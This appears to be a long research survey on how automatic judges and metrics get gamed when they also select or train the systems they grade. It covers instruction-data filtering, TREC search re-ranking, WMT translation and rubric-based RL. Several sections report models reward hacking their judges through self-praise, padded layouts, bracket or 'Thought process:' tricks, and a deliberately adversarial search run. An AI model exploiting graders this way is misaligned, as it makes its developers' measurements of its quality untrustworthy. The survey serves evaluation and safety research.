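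Some recent projects with the same overlap have checked their results. In *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the tasks and training examples and judged the student models. Regrading with GPT-5.4 reversed none of the main conclusions, and both judges measured the same gain of 0.100 for one model with 2 billion parameters. The paper acknowledges that the second judge addresses only the grading, since Claude still wrote all the training data.

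*ActReview* (2026) describes a model that writes peer reviews. GPT-5.4 helped build the training data, supplied rewards and graded the finished model. On 200 test cases, human raters and Claude, which played no part in the training, also preferred the model to all three rivals. As with the rankings of the African-language translation models, this agreement is weak evidence about the size of the lead.

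### Instruction data filtered by a judge

In *AlpaGasus*, the best-known early example of filtering by a judge, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) started with Alpaca, a set of 52,002 instructions with answers written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They had ChatGPT score the accuracy of each answer from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5. They then trained LLaMA models on these examples and had GPT-4 compare them with models trained on the full set. GPT-4 rated the models trained on filtered data higher on all four sets of test questions. It also rated them above models trained on 9,000 random examples.

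OpenAI models therefore wrote the data, filtered it and graded the result. The filtered and unfiltered models both learned from text-davinci-003, so any bonus for its style should benefit both. The larger concern is that, if ChatGPT and GPT-4 share a preference, the filter could have concentrated it in the training data.

Chen and colleagues had three people compare the two 13-billion-parameter models' answers to 160 prompts. The model trained on filtered data won 63 comparisons, tied 64 and lost 33. It won about two thirds of the comparisons that weren't ties. That result is unlikely to be due to chance, so the improvement over training on the full dataset was at least partly real.

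The gains on tests with fixed answers were small. Among models with 7 billion parameters, the one trained on filtered data outscored the one trained on randomly selected data on all four benchmarks, by 0.15 to 1.87 points. The 0.61-point gain on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, is one extra problem solved. Compared with training on the full dataset, filtering slightly raised scores on three benchmarks but lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 40.86 to 38.78. The filter removed 88% of the programming examples, compared with 82% of the whole dataset, and the model showed no advantage in coding.

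Chen and colleagues repeated the filtering with Claude-2, an Anthropic model, and kept GPT-4 as the judge. The student trained on the data Claude-2 selected still beat the one trained on the full data on three of the four test sets. Its advantage under GPT-4 therefore did not depend on filtering with an OpenAI model, although an OpenAI filter could still have produced a larger advantage.

### Varying the filter and the grader

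To measure such a bonus, researchers have to vary the judge that filters and the judge that grades. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, varied the grader. They had DeepSeek-V4-Flash score 15,406 answers from UltraFeedback in five formats, such as a rating from 1 to 5 or a tournament between answers. They kept the best answer to each prompt, selected the top 10%, 25% or 50% of those, and trained Qwen3-4B on each selection. For comparison, they also trained it on random selections. Four judges graded the trained models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which came from the same series as the filter.

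Preference leakage should produce an extra gain with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The table shows how many percentage points filtering added to the win rate over random selection when half of the best answers were kept.

| Scoring format | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemini | Grok | Olmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 4.8 | 8.6 | 8.2 | 2.6 |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 9.9 | 8.7 | 11.0 | 5.4 |
| Score from 0 to 100 | 8.0 | 8.8 | 9.1 | 3.8 |
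| Comparison with a fixed answer | 9.3 | 8.6 | 8.4 | 4.9 |
| Tournament | 6.4 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 4.7 |

The average gain is 7.7 points with the related judge, 8.0 with Gemini, 8.5 with Grok and 4.3 with Olmo. These gains show no sign of a family bonus, and adjusting for answer length and formatting changed them by less than 2 points. Three things limit the comparison. Judges that reach fewer clear verdicts show smaller gains, so Gondara and colleagues warn against comparing levels across judges. All four judges may share the preferences that the filter selected for. Only DeepSeek's selections went into training, so the study cannot show whether a Gemini filter would have done relatively better with a Gemini judge. Still, the result agrees with the low score that Li and colleagues found when judges only chose between answers.

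Tsai and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade every trained student model but varied the model that rated the training answers, using GPT-4o in some runs and an open model from the student's own family in others. The student writes five answers to a prompt, and the rater scores them alongside one answer from a stronger model. The student then trains on pairs of answers whose scores are far enough apart. Because the student generates new answers for the rater to score, the method is closer to training on a judge's rewards than to filtering an existing dataset.

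The Llama student's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose by 13.6 points with GPT-4o as the rater and by 8.4 with Llama-3.1-70B. The Mistral student's rose by 11.7 points with GPT-4o and by 9.5 with Mistral Large. The grader thus gave better results to the students whose answers it had helped to select, as we would expect if the evaluation were circular. But GPT-4o may also have been the better rater, and Tsai and colleagues say that their results can't separate the two explanations. Each figure comes from a single training run. Without the length adjustment, the Llama student's final win rates were almost the same with either rater (48.3% and 47.5%).

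In the GPT-4o runs, GPT-4o both chose the training data and wrote part of it, because it supplied the stronger model's answer to every prompt. Tsai and colleagues expected it to overrate those answers. They normally required a gap of two points between the answers in a pair, but accepted one point when a student's answer scored higher than GPT-4o's.

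## Search and translation systems whose outputs are picked by their evaluator

The cases so far involved training data. Scores can be inflated more when a metric picks among a system's finished outputs and then evaluates the ones it picked, because the same random errors that got an output picked also raise its final score. Search and translation offer good evidence on the size of this effect because both fields hold yearly competitions in which people also judge the results.

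### How a language model came to grade search results

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has compared search systems at its Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) for more than 30 years. Part of the 2024 conference covered retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model writes an answer from passages that a search system has found. For the search task, 19 teams submitted 77 runs, each containing one system's ranked lists of passages for all the test queries.

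Scoring a run requires relevance labels, which are grades for how well a passage answers a query. TREC used four:

- 0: the passage has nothing to do with the query.
- 1: the passage seems related but contains no part of an answer.
- 2: the passage contains at least part of an answer, which may be unclear or buried in other material.
- 3: the passage is devoted to the query and contains at least part of an answer.

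Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) turns these labels into a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of a ranking. In a common version, each passage adds its label divided by log₂(position + 1), so a good passage counts for less further down the list. NDCG is the total divided by the total for the best possible order. For example, if only two passages are relevant, with labels 3 and 2, and a system ranks them first and third, its total is 3 ÷ 1 + 2 ÷ 2 = 4. The best order gives 3 ÷ 1 + 2 ÷ 1.585 = 4.26, so the NDCG is 0.94.

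Human labels are expensive, and NIST's assessors labelled only 27 of the 301 queries in the traditional way. UMBRELA, an open-source tool that prompts GPT-4o to assign the same four grades, labelled all 301. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) compared how the two sets of labels ranked systems on the 27 shared queries. They used Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For NDCG over the top 20 passages, tau was 0.89, so the rankings disagreed on only about one pair in 18.

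They concluded that UMBRELA can replace fully manual labelling for comparing runs. Having assessors label only the passages that UMBRELA had not rejected, or correct UMBRELA's labels, brought no obvious benefit.

### Re-ranking with the evaluator's own labels

Clarke and Dietz (2024) reject that conclusion in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. They argue that labelling and ranking are the same task, since both predict how relevant a passage is to a query. A developer can therefore use UMBRELA as the last step of a search system. Dietz and colleagues compare this to letting the top ten results from BM25, an old formula that ranks documents by matching keywords, define what is relevant. BM25 would then score perfectly, and nobody would accept such a test.

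To simulate the effect, Clarke and Dietz sorted the passages in each TREC 2024 run by their UMBRELA labels, keeping the original order among passages with equal labels. Twelve systems then had an NDCG above 0.95 when scored with UMBRELA's labels, but between 0.68 and 0.72 when scored with human labels.

The high scores are almost automatic, because sorting passages by the labels that define the score puts them in the best possible order. A system can then lose marks only for good passages it failed to retrieve. But re-ranking may not explain the entire gap of at least 0.23, because UMBRELA is also more lenient than people. On the 27 queries, it labelled about a third of the passages irrelevant, while the assessors labelled about half irrelevant. Comparing each system's gap before and after re-ranking would separate the two effects.

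Re-ranking also made UMBRELA's ordering of the systems less reliable. The table shows Kendall's tau between the orderings based on UMBRELA's labels and those based on human labels.

| Systems compared | As submitted | After re-ranking with UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top five systems after re-ranking, tau was −0.40, meaning the two sets of labels ordered seven of the ten pairs of systems differently. But agreement among the best systems was already weak before re-ranking. Re-ranking also makes the systems more alike, since they all sort their passages by the same labels, and with only 27 queries even the human ordering of five similar systems is uncertain. Some of the fall in tau would probably have happened with any shared re-ranker. A useful control would be to re-rank with an unrelated model and still evaluate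 with UMBRELA.

Re-ranking with UMBRELA also consistently improved the results when they were scored with human labels. A developer who added this step would have a better search engine but could no longer use UMBRELA to measure the improvement.

### A run designed to exploit the evaluator

A team that included Clarke had tested the same weakness during the competition. For a run called uwc1, the team pooled the top 20 passages from 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had a language model compare the best ones in pairs. The run came fifth by UMBRELA's labels and 28th by human labels. This is adversarial Goodhart in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, because the team set out to game the metric.

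The team did this without using UMBRELA. Its prompt was different, but both systems ran on GPT-4o, so the two sets of grades probably shared many errors. Keeping the official prompt secret would therefore not have prevented the problem. Clarke and Dietz also point to a submitted run that scored 0.81 with UMBRELA's labels and 0.63 with human ones, so large gaps also occur outside their simulation.

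The same team's other run, uwc2, shows that grading by a language model can bring real improvement. The team used another published prompt to re-rank the organisers' baseline, which rose from ninth place to fourth by human labels and from seventh to third by UMBRELA's.

### Why both findings can be true

Upadhyay and colleagues tested UMBRELA mostly on systems that had not used a language model to grade their passages. UMBRELA made many errors on these systems, and the average tau for individual queries was only 0.553. But an error that helps a system on one query may hurt it on another, so many errors cancel out in the average over 27 queries. If a system picks passages by their UMBRELA labels, then on every query it favors the passages that UMBRELA overrates. These errors all raise its score, so averaging over more queries cannot remove them.

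The overall correlation is also high partly because any reasonable evaluator can separate the weak systems from the strong ones. Without the bottom 15 systems, tau drops from 0.89 to 0.84, and among the top 20 it is 0.51. Researchers need accuracy among the top systems to show that a new method beats the best existing one.

UMBRELA can also underrate a system that is better than UMBRELA. When assessors corrected its labels, they upgraded 75 passages from "related" to "perfectly relevant". One of these mentioned goth only in passing but helped answer a query about the social issues that goth rock addressed. A search system that ranked such passages first would score worse by UMBRELA's labels. The human labels can also be wrong. Upadhyay and colleagues sided with UMBRELA in some of its disagreements with the assessors, and they did not have two assessors label the same queries, so it is unclear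 how often people would have disagreed with each other.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Translation systems can also choose among their own outputs. The simplest way is to score each candidate with a QE metric and keep the best. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding instead uses a metric that normally needs a human reference, such as COMET or BLEURT, and substitutes the system's other candidates for the reference:

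1. The model writes many translations of the same source text, say 100.
2. The metric scores the first candidate against each of the other 99, treating each in turn as if it were the reference.
3. The system averages those 99 scores.
4. It repeats this for every candidate and releases the one with the highest average.

With H for the set of candidates and M for the metric, the system chooses

ŷ = argmax over h in H of the average of M(x, h, h′), taken over the other candidates h′

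The reasoning is that the model produces good translations more often than any particular bad one, so a translation that resembles many of the others is a safe choice. With three candidates, for example, A and B might score 0.8 against each other, A and C 0.7, and B and C 0.4. The averages are then 0.75 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.55 for C, so the system outputs A.

The output the metric picks may be a good translation, or it may have features that the metric rewards regardless of the reference. If the same metric then scores that output against a human reference, much of the advantage from those features remains. Pombal and colleagues, who study metric interference in both filtering and decoding, report a case in which COMET shifted by nearly two points while chrF, which compares only characters, did not change, so a developer who looked only at COMET would have reported a clear gain.

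The distortion also affected metrics that were not used for selection but correlated with the one that was. The second judge in the email example had the same problem. Pombal and colleagues offer MINTADJUST to correct scores affected in this way.

### Automatic and human rankings at WMT24 and WMT25

Participants in the WMT translation competition have repeatedly optimised for the metrics that rank them. In 2024, Unbabel, the translation company that developed the COMET metric, entered TOWER-V2, a system that chose among candidate translations using several quality metrics. It came first by automatic metrics in every language pair, but human raters did not place it first in every pair.

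The organisers warned of a similar problem the next year. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) wrote that the automatic results might favour systems that used QE or MBR to choose their outputs, and that the human ranking would replace the automatic one.

The automatic ranking, AutoRank, combined five scores for most language pairs. Two came from GEMBA-ESA, a prompt that has a language model judge translations, with GPT-4.1 and Command A as the judges. The others came from MetricX, XCOMET and COMETKiwi. For each metric, the organisers subtracted the median system's score and divided by the distance between the best system and the 25th percentile, so that a few terrible systems would not shrink the differences among the others. They then averaged each system's five results and rescaled the averages so that the best system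 got 1.

The WMT25 organisers mixed different kinds of metric to balance their weaknesses, but participants had access to the same metrics. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that eleven teams used MBR decoding and nine used QE separately. The organisers had hoped that GEMBA-ESA would reduce the bias towards re-ranking, but some teams used it as a reward in training. The organisers also published COMETKiwi scores for most of the recommended training data to help teams filter it, and then used a larger version of COMETKiwi in AutoRank. Any team that filtered its data with these scores was therefore ranked partly by a closely related metric.

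Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system from Tencent, came first on AutoRank in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people evaluated. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with the human raters, reaching the top group in 14 pairs. The table compares the two systems on translation from English. Human scores run from 0 to 100.

| Target language | AutoRank, Shy (lower is better) | AutoRank, Gemini | Human score, Shy | Human score, Gemini |
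|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 1.0 | 1.8 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Estonian | 1.0 | 2.5 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| Japanese | 1.0 | 2.5 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Russian | 1.0 | 4.4 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Czech | 1.0 | 3.4 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Italian | 1.0 | 4.4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Chinese | 1.0 | 4.0 | 88.2 | 83.8 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT was a strong system. It came close to Gemini in several languages, beat it in Chinese, and was the best of the small open systems in ten language pairs. AutoRank was wrong mainly about its lead. Kocmi and colleagues suggest this may be because the system was trained with XCOMET and GEMBA as rewards. If so, the metrics influenced its outputs mostly indirectly, through training, unlike in search, where re-ranking acts on the outputs themselves.

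Laniqo is closer to direct selection, because it picked its translations with MBR and QE. For English to Czech, it had the same AutoRank score as Command A, 8.8, but human raters gave it 66.1 and Command A 76.4. For English to Italian, its AutoRank score of 7.6 was better than Claude 4's 8.4, but its human score was 53.4, compared with 72.1 for Claude 4. Laniqo had also used preference tuning, so the gap can't be attributed to output selection alone. Algharb also used MBR and QE, and raters put it first for English to Chinese, ahead of several systems with similar or better AutoRank scores. A system that picks its outputs with a metric can therefore still be the best, but the metric is a poor guide to whether it is.

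For Egyptian Arabic, the four systems with the best AutoRank scores all received less than 4 points out of 100 from the raters, while GPT-4.1 received 77.0. Kocmi and colleagues note that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, an error that QE metrics would probably miss because they usually don't take the target language as an input. Choosing among candidates with such a metric would not correct this error, though it may not have caused it.

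AutoRank also influenced which systems people evaluated. The organisers could evaluate about 18 systems per language pair, so they took the top eight small open systems on AutoRank and filled the remaining places with the next best systems of any kind. A good system that the metrics underrated could be left out of the human evaluation and keep its automatic rank as its official result.

Human ratings have their own weaknesses. For English to Chinese, where Shy-hunyuan-MT outscored Gemini, different annotators' scores for the same translations correlated at only 0.23. Serbian uses two alphabets, and some annotators inconsistently penalised whole passages for being in Latin script, regardless of translation quality.

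### Human evaluation at WMT26

For the following year, WMT (2026) announced that people would evaluate every main entry except obviously broken systems, and that it would publish no preliminary automatic ranking. AutoRank therefore no longer influenced which systems people evaluated. Teams could still choose their outputs automatically. For example, *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a language model that compares two candidate translations and picks the more accurate one.

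The human ratings also gave an unusually direct test of selection by a metric. Many of the language pairs had no human reference translations, so Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (*In the Blind*, 2026) built substitutes. They had seven models translate 3,277 documents under various prompts, used QE metrics to select one translation of each document, and entered the selected translations in the competition as if they came from an ordinary system.

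Their first method combined the rankings from MetricX and COMETKiwi, and 154 of the documents it selected appeared to be in the wrong language. About nine were false alarms, but most were real errors, such as fluent Russian in place of Kazakh. Choosing among the top three candidates by a form of MBR reduced the number only to 87, because two candidates that are both in Russian resemble each other, which raises their MBR scores. Subtracting a penalty for the wrong language brought the number to zero.

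Kanojia and colleagues made their final selection with MetricX, which had agreed best with the human ratings from WMT25. Even so, it had identified the better of two translations only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The table compares the human ratings of the selected translations at WMT26 with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro's own entry on the same passages.

| Source of the selected translation | Passages | Selected translations | Gemini 3.1 Pro's entry |
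|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4,912 | 81.4 | 82.8 |
| One of five open models | 2,541 | 65.2 | 82.5 |

Gemini's entry scored almost the same in both groups, so the second group of passages was not harder to translate. The selection step had rejected better translations. Kanojia and colleagues roughly estimate that always keeping a candidate from GPT-5.5 or Gemini would have raised the overall score from 75.9 to 81.3. The selected documents had a better average MetricX score than those from the first method, so that score would not have revealed the loss.

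Much of the loss came from TranslateGemma, which had the best average MetricX score of the seven models. Google had used MetricX to select TranslateGemma's training data and as a reward in its training. The model may therefore have learned to produce translations that MetricX overrates, but the study did not test this explanation. MetricX also overrated translations from another open model, HY-MT, and may simply miss errors that are common in speech transcripts, where the selected translations did worst.

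Like UMBRELA's labels, the finished references were still good enough to rank most systems. On passages that also had a human translation, Kanojia and colleagues ranked 30 systems by their chrF similarity to the selected references and, separately, to the human translations. The first ranking had a tau of 0.83 with the human ratings, and the second had 0.82. Over the whole test, however, GPT-5.5, which had written 23% of the references, had the highest chrF score of any system but placed eighth with the human raters.

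## Training on a judge's scores and checking with a second judge

A developer who lets a metric pick a model's best outputs can train the model on them, as Finkelstein and colleagues did with translations, and then do the same with the new model. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) describes a loop of this kind, called rejection sampling:

1. The model writes 32 answers to each prompt.
2. A reward model, which is a metric trained to predict people's preferences, scores the answers.
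3. The developer keeps the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, 2,048 answers in all.
4. The developer trains the model on them, and the new model starts again at step 1.

The loop ends when the scores level off. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes rejection sampling as widely used but poorly documented.

Step 3 is a filter, but the loop selects more strongly for high scores than filtering an archive does. A filter on the company's old emails can't find more apologies than the staff wrote. In the loop, a model that has already learned to apologise writes the next candidates, and the judge picks the most apologetic ones.

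Reinforcement learning trains on the score itself. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes a group of answers to one prompt, often 16. Each answer's weight in training is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the model more likely to write answers that score above average and less likely to write the others. After one small update, the model writes new answers. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) puts fine-tuning, rejection sampling and GRPO in one framework, where they differ in the source of the answers, the source of the reward and how much each answer counts. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) likewise treats training on filtered outputs as reward-weighted training that leaves out the bad examples.

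*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) points out that a reward model and a metric do the same job, yet fewer than 10% of the citations in either field go to the other. Early researchers used word-overlap metrics as rewards, and their models learned to write clumsy text that scored well.

### The proxy and the gold model

Measuring this kind of failure requires a score for true quality at every stage of training, and human ratings are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used this "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the results. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

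The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. When the proxy picked the best of n answers, this formula fitted the gold score:

gold score = d × (α − βd)

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the outputs have moved from those of the starting model. The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors cancel it. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores.

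In the email calculation, quality kept rising with the judge's score, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues note that regressional Goodhart with well-behaved noise always gives this result, so something else must explain the fall in their gold score, such as heavier-tailed errors or extremal Goodhart.

Researchers still use this design. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trains proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. In such experiments, the gold model is right by definition because it supplied the labels. The studies below use a strong judge as the gold standard for real tasks, where the judge can be wrong.

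### Rubrics and the two-judge protocol

Many developers now use rubrics as rewards for tasks without a single right answer, such as medical advice. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. A judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the share of the total weight that those criteria carry. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and an answer meets the first and last, its reward is 0.7. One medical rubric has 16 criteria for a question about the ages at which children get a common elbow injury. Several check the ages, but one requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity".

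In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, they gave the model a fixed set of new questions and had both the training judge and a "gold" judge grade the same answers. The gold judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another family, which lowers the risk of preference leakage. It costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, which is too expensive for grading every answer during training.

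On the medical questions, both scores rose until about step 240, when the gold judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then declined while the training judge's score climbed to 72%, and the gap grew from 29 to 44 points. On the science questions, the gold score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600.

Yang and colleagues draw conclusions only from how the gap changes, not from its size. Suppose the training judge is always *a* points too generous and the gold judge always *b* points too strict. These biases add *a* + *b* to the gap at every step, however good or bad the answers are. A fixed bias moves a whole curve up or down without changing its shape, so it cannot make one score fall while the other rises.

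A metric preference is not a fixed bias in this sense. A judge that adds two marks for every bullet point adds more marks as the model writes more bullet points, and the protocol detects this growth. A preference that both judges share equally cancels out, as it does in the preference leakage score.

A widening gap is also weaker evidence than scores that move in opposite directions. If the training judge's score rose two points for every one-point rise in the gold judge's score, the gap would widen as the answers improved. This could explain part of the increase from 29 to 44, but not the fall in the gold score.

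The gold judge might still have a bias that grows during training, for example if it gave lower scores to a layout that the model used more and more. Yang and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out from the two scores alone, so they looked at answers from late in training. These consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and on the science questions every one ran to the length limit. A reader would probably have disliked these answers too, but no people rated them.

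### Dropping criteria at random

The same researchers tried to make the reward harder to exploit. At each training step, they removed a new random share of each rubric's criteria, always keeping at least three. They scored all 16 answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria and used the full rubric for evaluation. The method needs no extra calls to the judge because the judge already grades all the criteria at once.

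The idea is that a standard layout which satisfies "well-organized" on every prompt now earns its reward only some of the time. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. On average, though, the method doesn't change which answers the training favours. If each criterion drops out with probability f, an answer's expected advantage over its group, before GRPO rescales it, shrinks by the factor 1 − f for good and bad answers alike. The method does add noise, most of all to answers whose advantage depends on one heavily weighted criterion.

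The table shows the gold judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medical, best | Medical, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. With half the criteria dropped, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Using the gold judge to stop training without dropout near its peak score would have produced a better science model than either dropout run at step 600.

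The medical gains may be partly luck. Nearly every result comes from a single training run, but the researchers ran one medical setting twice, using a 4-billion-parameter model with half the criteria dropped. The model's late score was 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, compared with 23.2 for the single run without dropout. That 3.1-point difference between identical set-ups is larger than the medical gain of 2.0 in the table, though the science gain of 7.0 is more convincing.

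Block dropout refines ordinary dropout by removing criteria with similar wording together. If two criteria measure the same thing and the removal rate is 50%, ordinary dropout removes both only 25% of the time, whereas block dropout removes both 50% of the time. Block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the reported comparisons. The 2.8-point gain comes from one pair of runs in the medical setting, and block dropout scored 1.1 points lower in the other pair. Dropping 60% of the criteria individually did slightly worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of quality.

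### Weak judges, strong judges and incomplete rubrics

An obvious alternative is to train with a better judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science rubrics, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then regraded the answers with the same rubrics.

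Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what they call the exploitation rate, the weighted share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, it rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

Before training, the weak judge had looked only modestly worse than the panel members. On a separate set of answers graded by human experts, its F1 score, a measure of agreement with those grades, was 76.3 for medicine and 74.5 for science, while the panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3. This gap on ordinary answers was little indication of what would happen under training.

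A language model sorted the false credits into three groups of similar size. The weak judge accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited claims that an answer only implied, or gave credit for matching the general topic instead of the specific point. The strong judge made the same kinds of error about one seventh as often. Training did not change the proportions much, so the trained model seems to have led the weak judge to make more of each kind of error, not new kinds.

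The two models diverged similarly on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. The other model reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316. GPT-4.1 graded these answers, so the check is less independent than readers might expect from rubrics written by physicians.

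A better judge can't correct a poor rubric. After the strong-judge medical run, the three-judge panel compared answers from the trained and original models, with and without the rubric. On 432 prompts, a majority of the panel had a clear favourite in both comparisons. The panel preferred the trained model on 373 of these prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original on 355 without it.

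The trained model's answers had almost tripled in length. Their average rating for completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63 on a scale of 1 to 7, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. The exploitation rate cannot reveal this problem because it compares two judges that share a rubric.

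However, the instructions for the comparison without a rubric told the judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This is sensible for medical advice, but different instructions might have produced a smaller reversal. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell less, from 4.64 to 4.41.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the training judge's score kept rising until the end or nearly the end. A developer could use this likelihood to decide when to stop training, but it can't reveal whether the rubric has the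 wrong criteria, because it treats the rubric as the target.

### Adding a known preference to the judge

Real judges have many preferences at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a model has learned. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately added a known preference. They trained Qwen3-4B on an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 for any answer with a chosen feature, and used the score without the bonus, the clean score, as the reference. They therefore knew B from the email calculation, although both scores still included the ordinary judge's own preferences.

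The researchers tested four features on two tasks. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to collect the bonus while its clean score levelled off or fell. They determined when this began from the gap between the two scores and from how common the feature was among top-scoring answers.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio early in training | Start (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Kind closing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
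| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Praise for its own answer | 0.57 | 460 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | Three-part layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Praise for its own answer | 0.53 | 478 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that, in the first 60 steps, answers with the feature were more likely to be good than answers without it. Within each task, the model exploited a feature earlier if the feature was associated with good answers. This resembles the positive covariance between quality and preference that increased inflation in the email example. Six runs can't establish a general rule, and the features differ in other ways, such as the three-part layout being harder for the model to produce on request than the others.

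The damage also appeared on outside tests. Training with the plain judge raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. On IFBench, an instruction test that programs can check, the instruction model trained without the bonus scored 33.3 and the one trained with it scored 23.7. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the model trained without the bonus scored 8.5 and the one trained with it scored 10.5, so a developer who used only Arena-Hard as a second check would have chosen the worse model. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favors some of the same features that the training rewarded.

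The researchers then tested whether an AI agent could use the training logs to find when the exploitation began. The agent was not given the clean score or told about the bonus. It compared early and late answers, formed a hypothesis and narrowed down the step where the exploitation started. Its best version was off by 20 steps on average. When the same underlying model only checked answers at fixed intervals, it missed three of the six cases, even though it was also given the trained model's reasoning. In the cases it detected, it was off by at least 72 steps on average.

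The comparison covers only the six runs in which exploitation occurred, so it doesn't measure the false alarm rate. The agent also had tools for finding known kinds of shortcuts, and it might do worse on unfamiliar ones.

### Predicting which flaw a model will exploit

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether a developer could predict the exploitation before training. Some judges that grade mathematics accept an answer containing only an opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". A model can learn such a trick only if it sometimes produces it and the judge then rewards it. The researchers therefore multiplied the rate at which the model produces a pattern by the rate at which the judge rewards it, and called the result, counted per training step, the pattern's exposure.

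In this set-up, the model wrote 256 answers per step. A pattern that appears in 4% of answers and that the judge accepts 60% of the time would be rewarded about 6 times per step. A pattern that appears in only 0.3% of answers but is accepted 90% of the time would be rewarded about 0.7 times. The first is the greater danger, although a test of the judge alone would flag the second because the judge accepts it more often.

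The model exploited a flaw in its judge in 12 of the 36 main training runs, which used seven judges in total. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but was the pattern the judge accepted most often in only 6. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether it would fail. One judge with a balanced accuracy of 0.979 failed in all three runs on hard problems, while a related judge with a balanced accuracy of 0.933 failed in one.

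This changes how a developer should choose a training judge, because its safety depends partly on the model it will train.

The evidence is narrow because the researchers used one model with 1.5 billion parameters and had to plant the patterns in its earlier training data, since it almost never produced them by itself. Exposure also predicts only the first flaw. In several runs, another pattern that the judge accepted more often eventually replaced it.

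### Selection without any training

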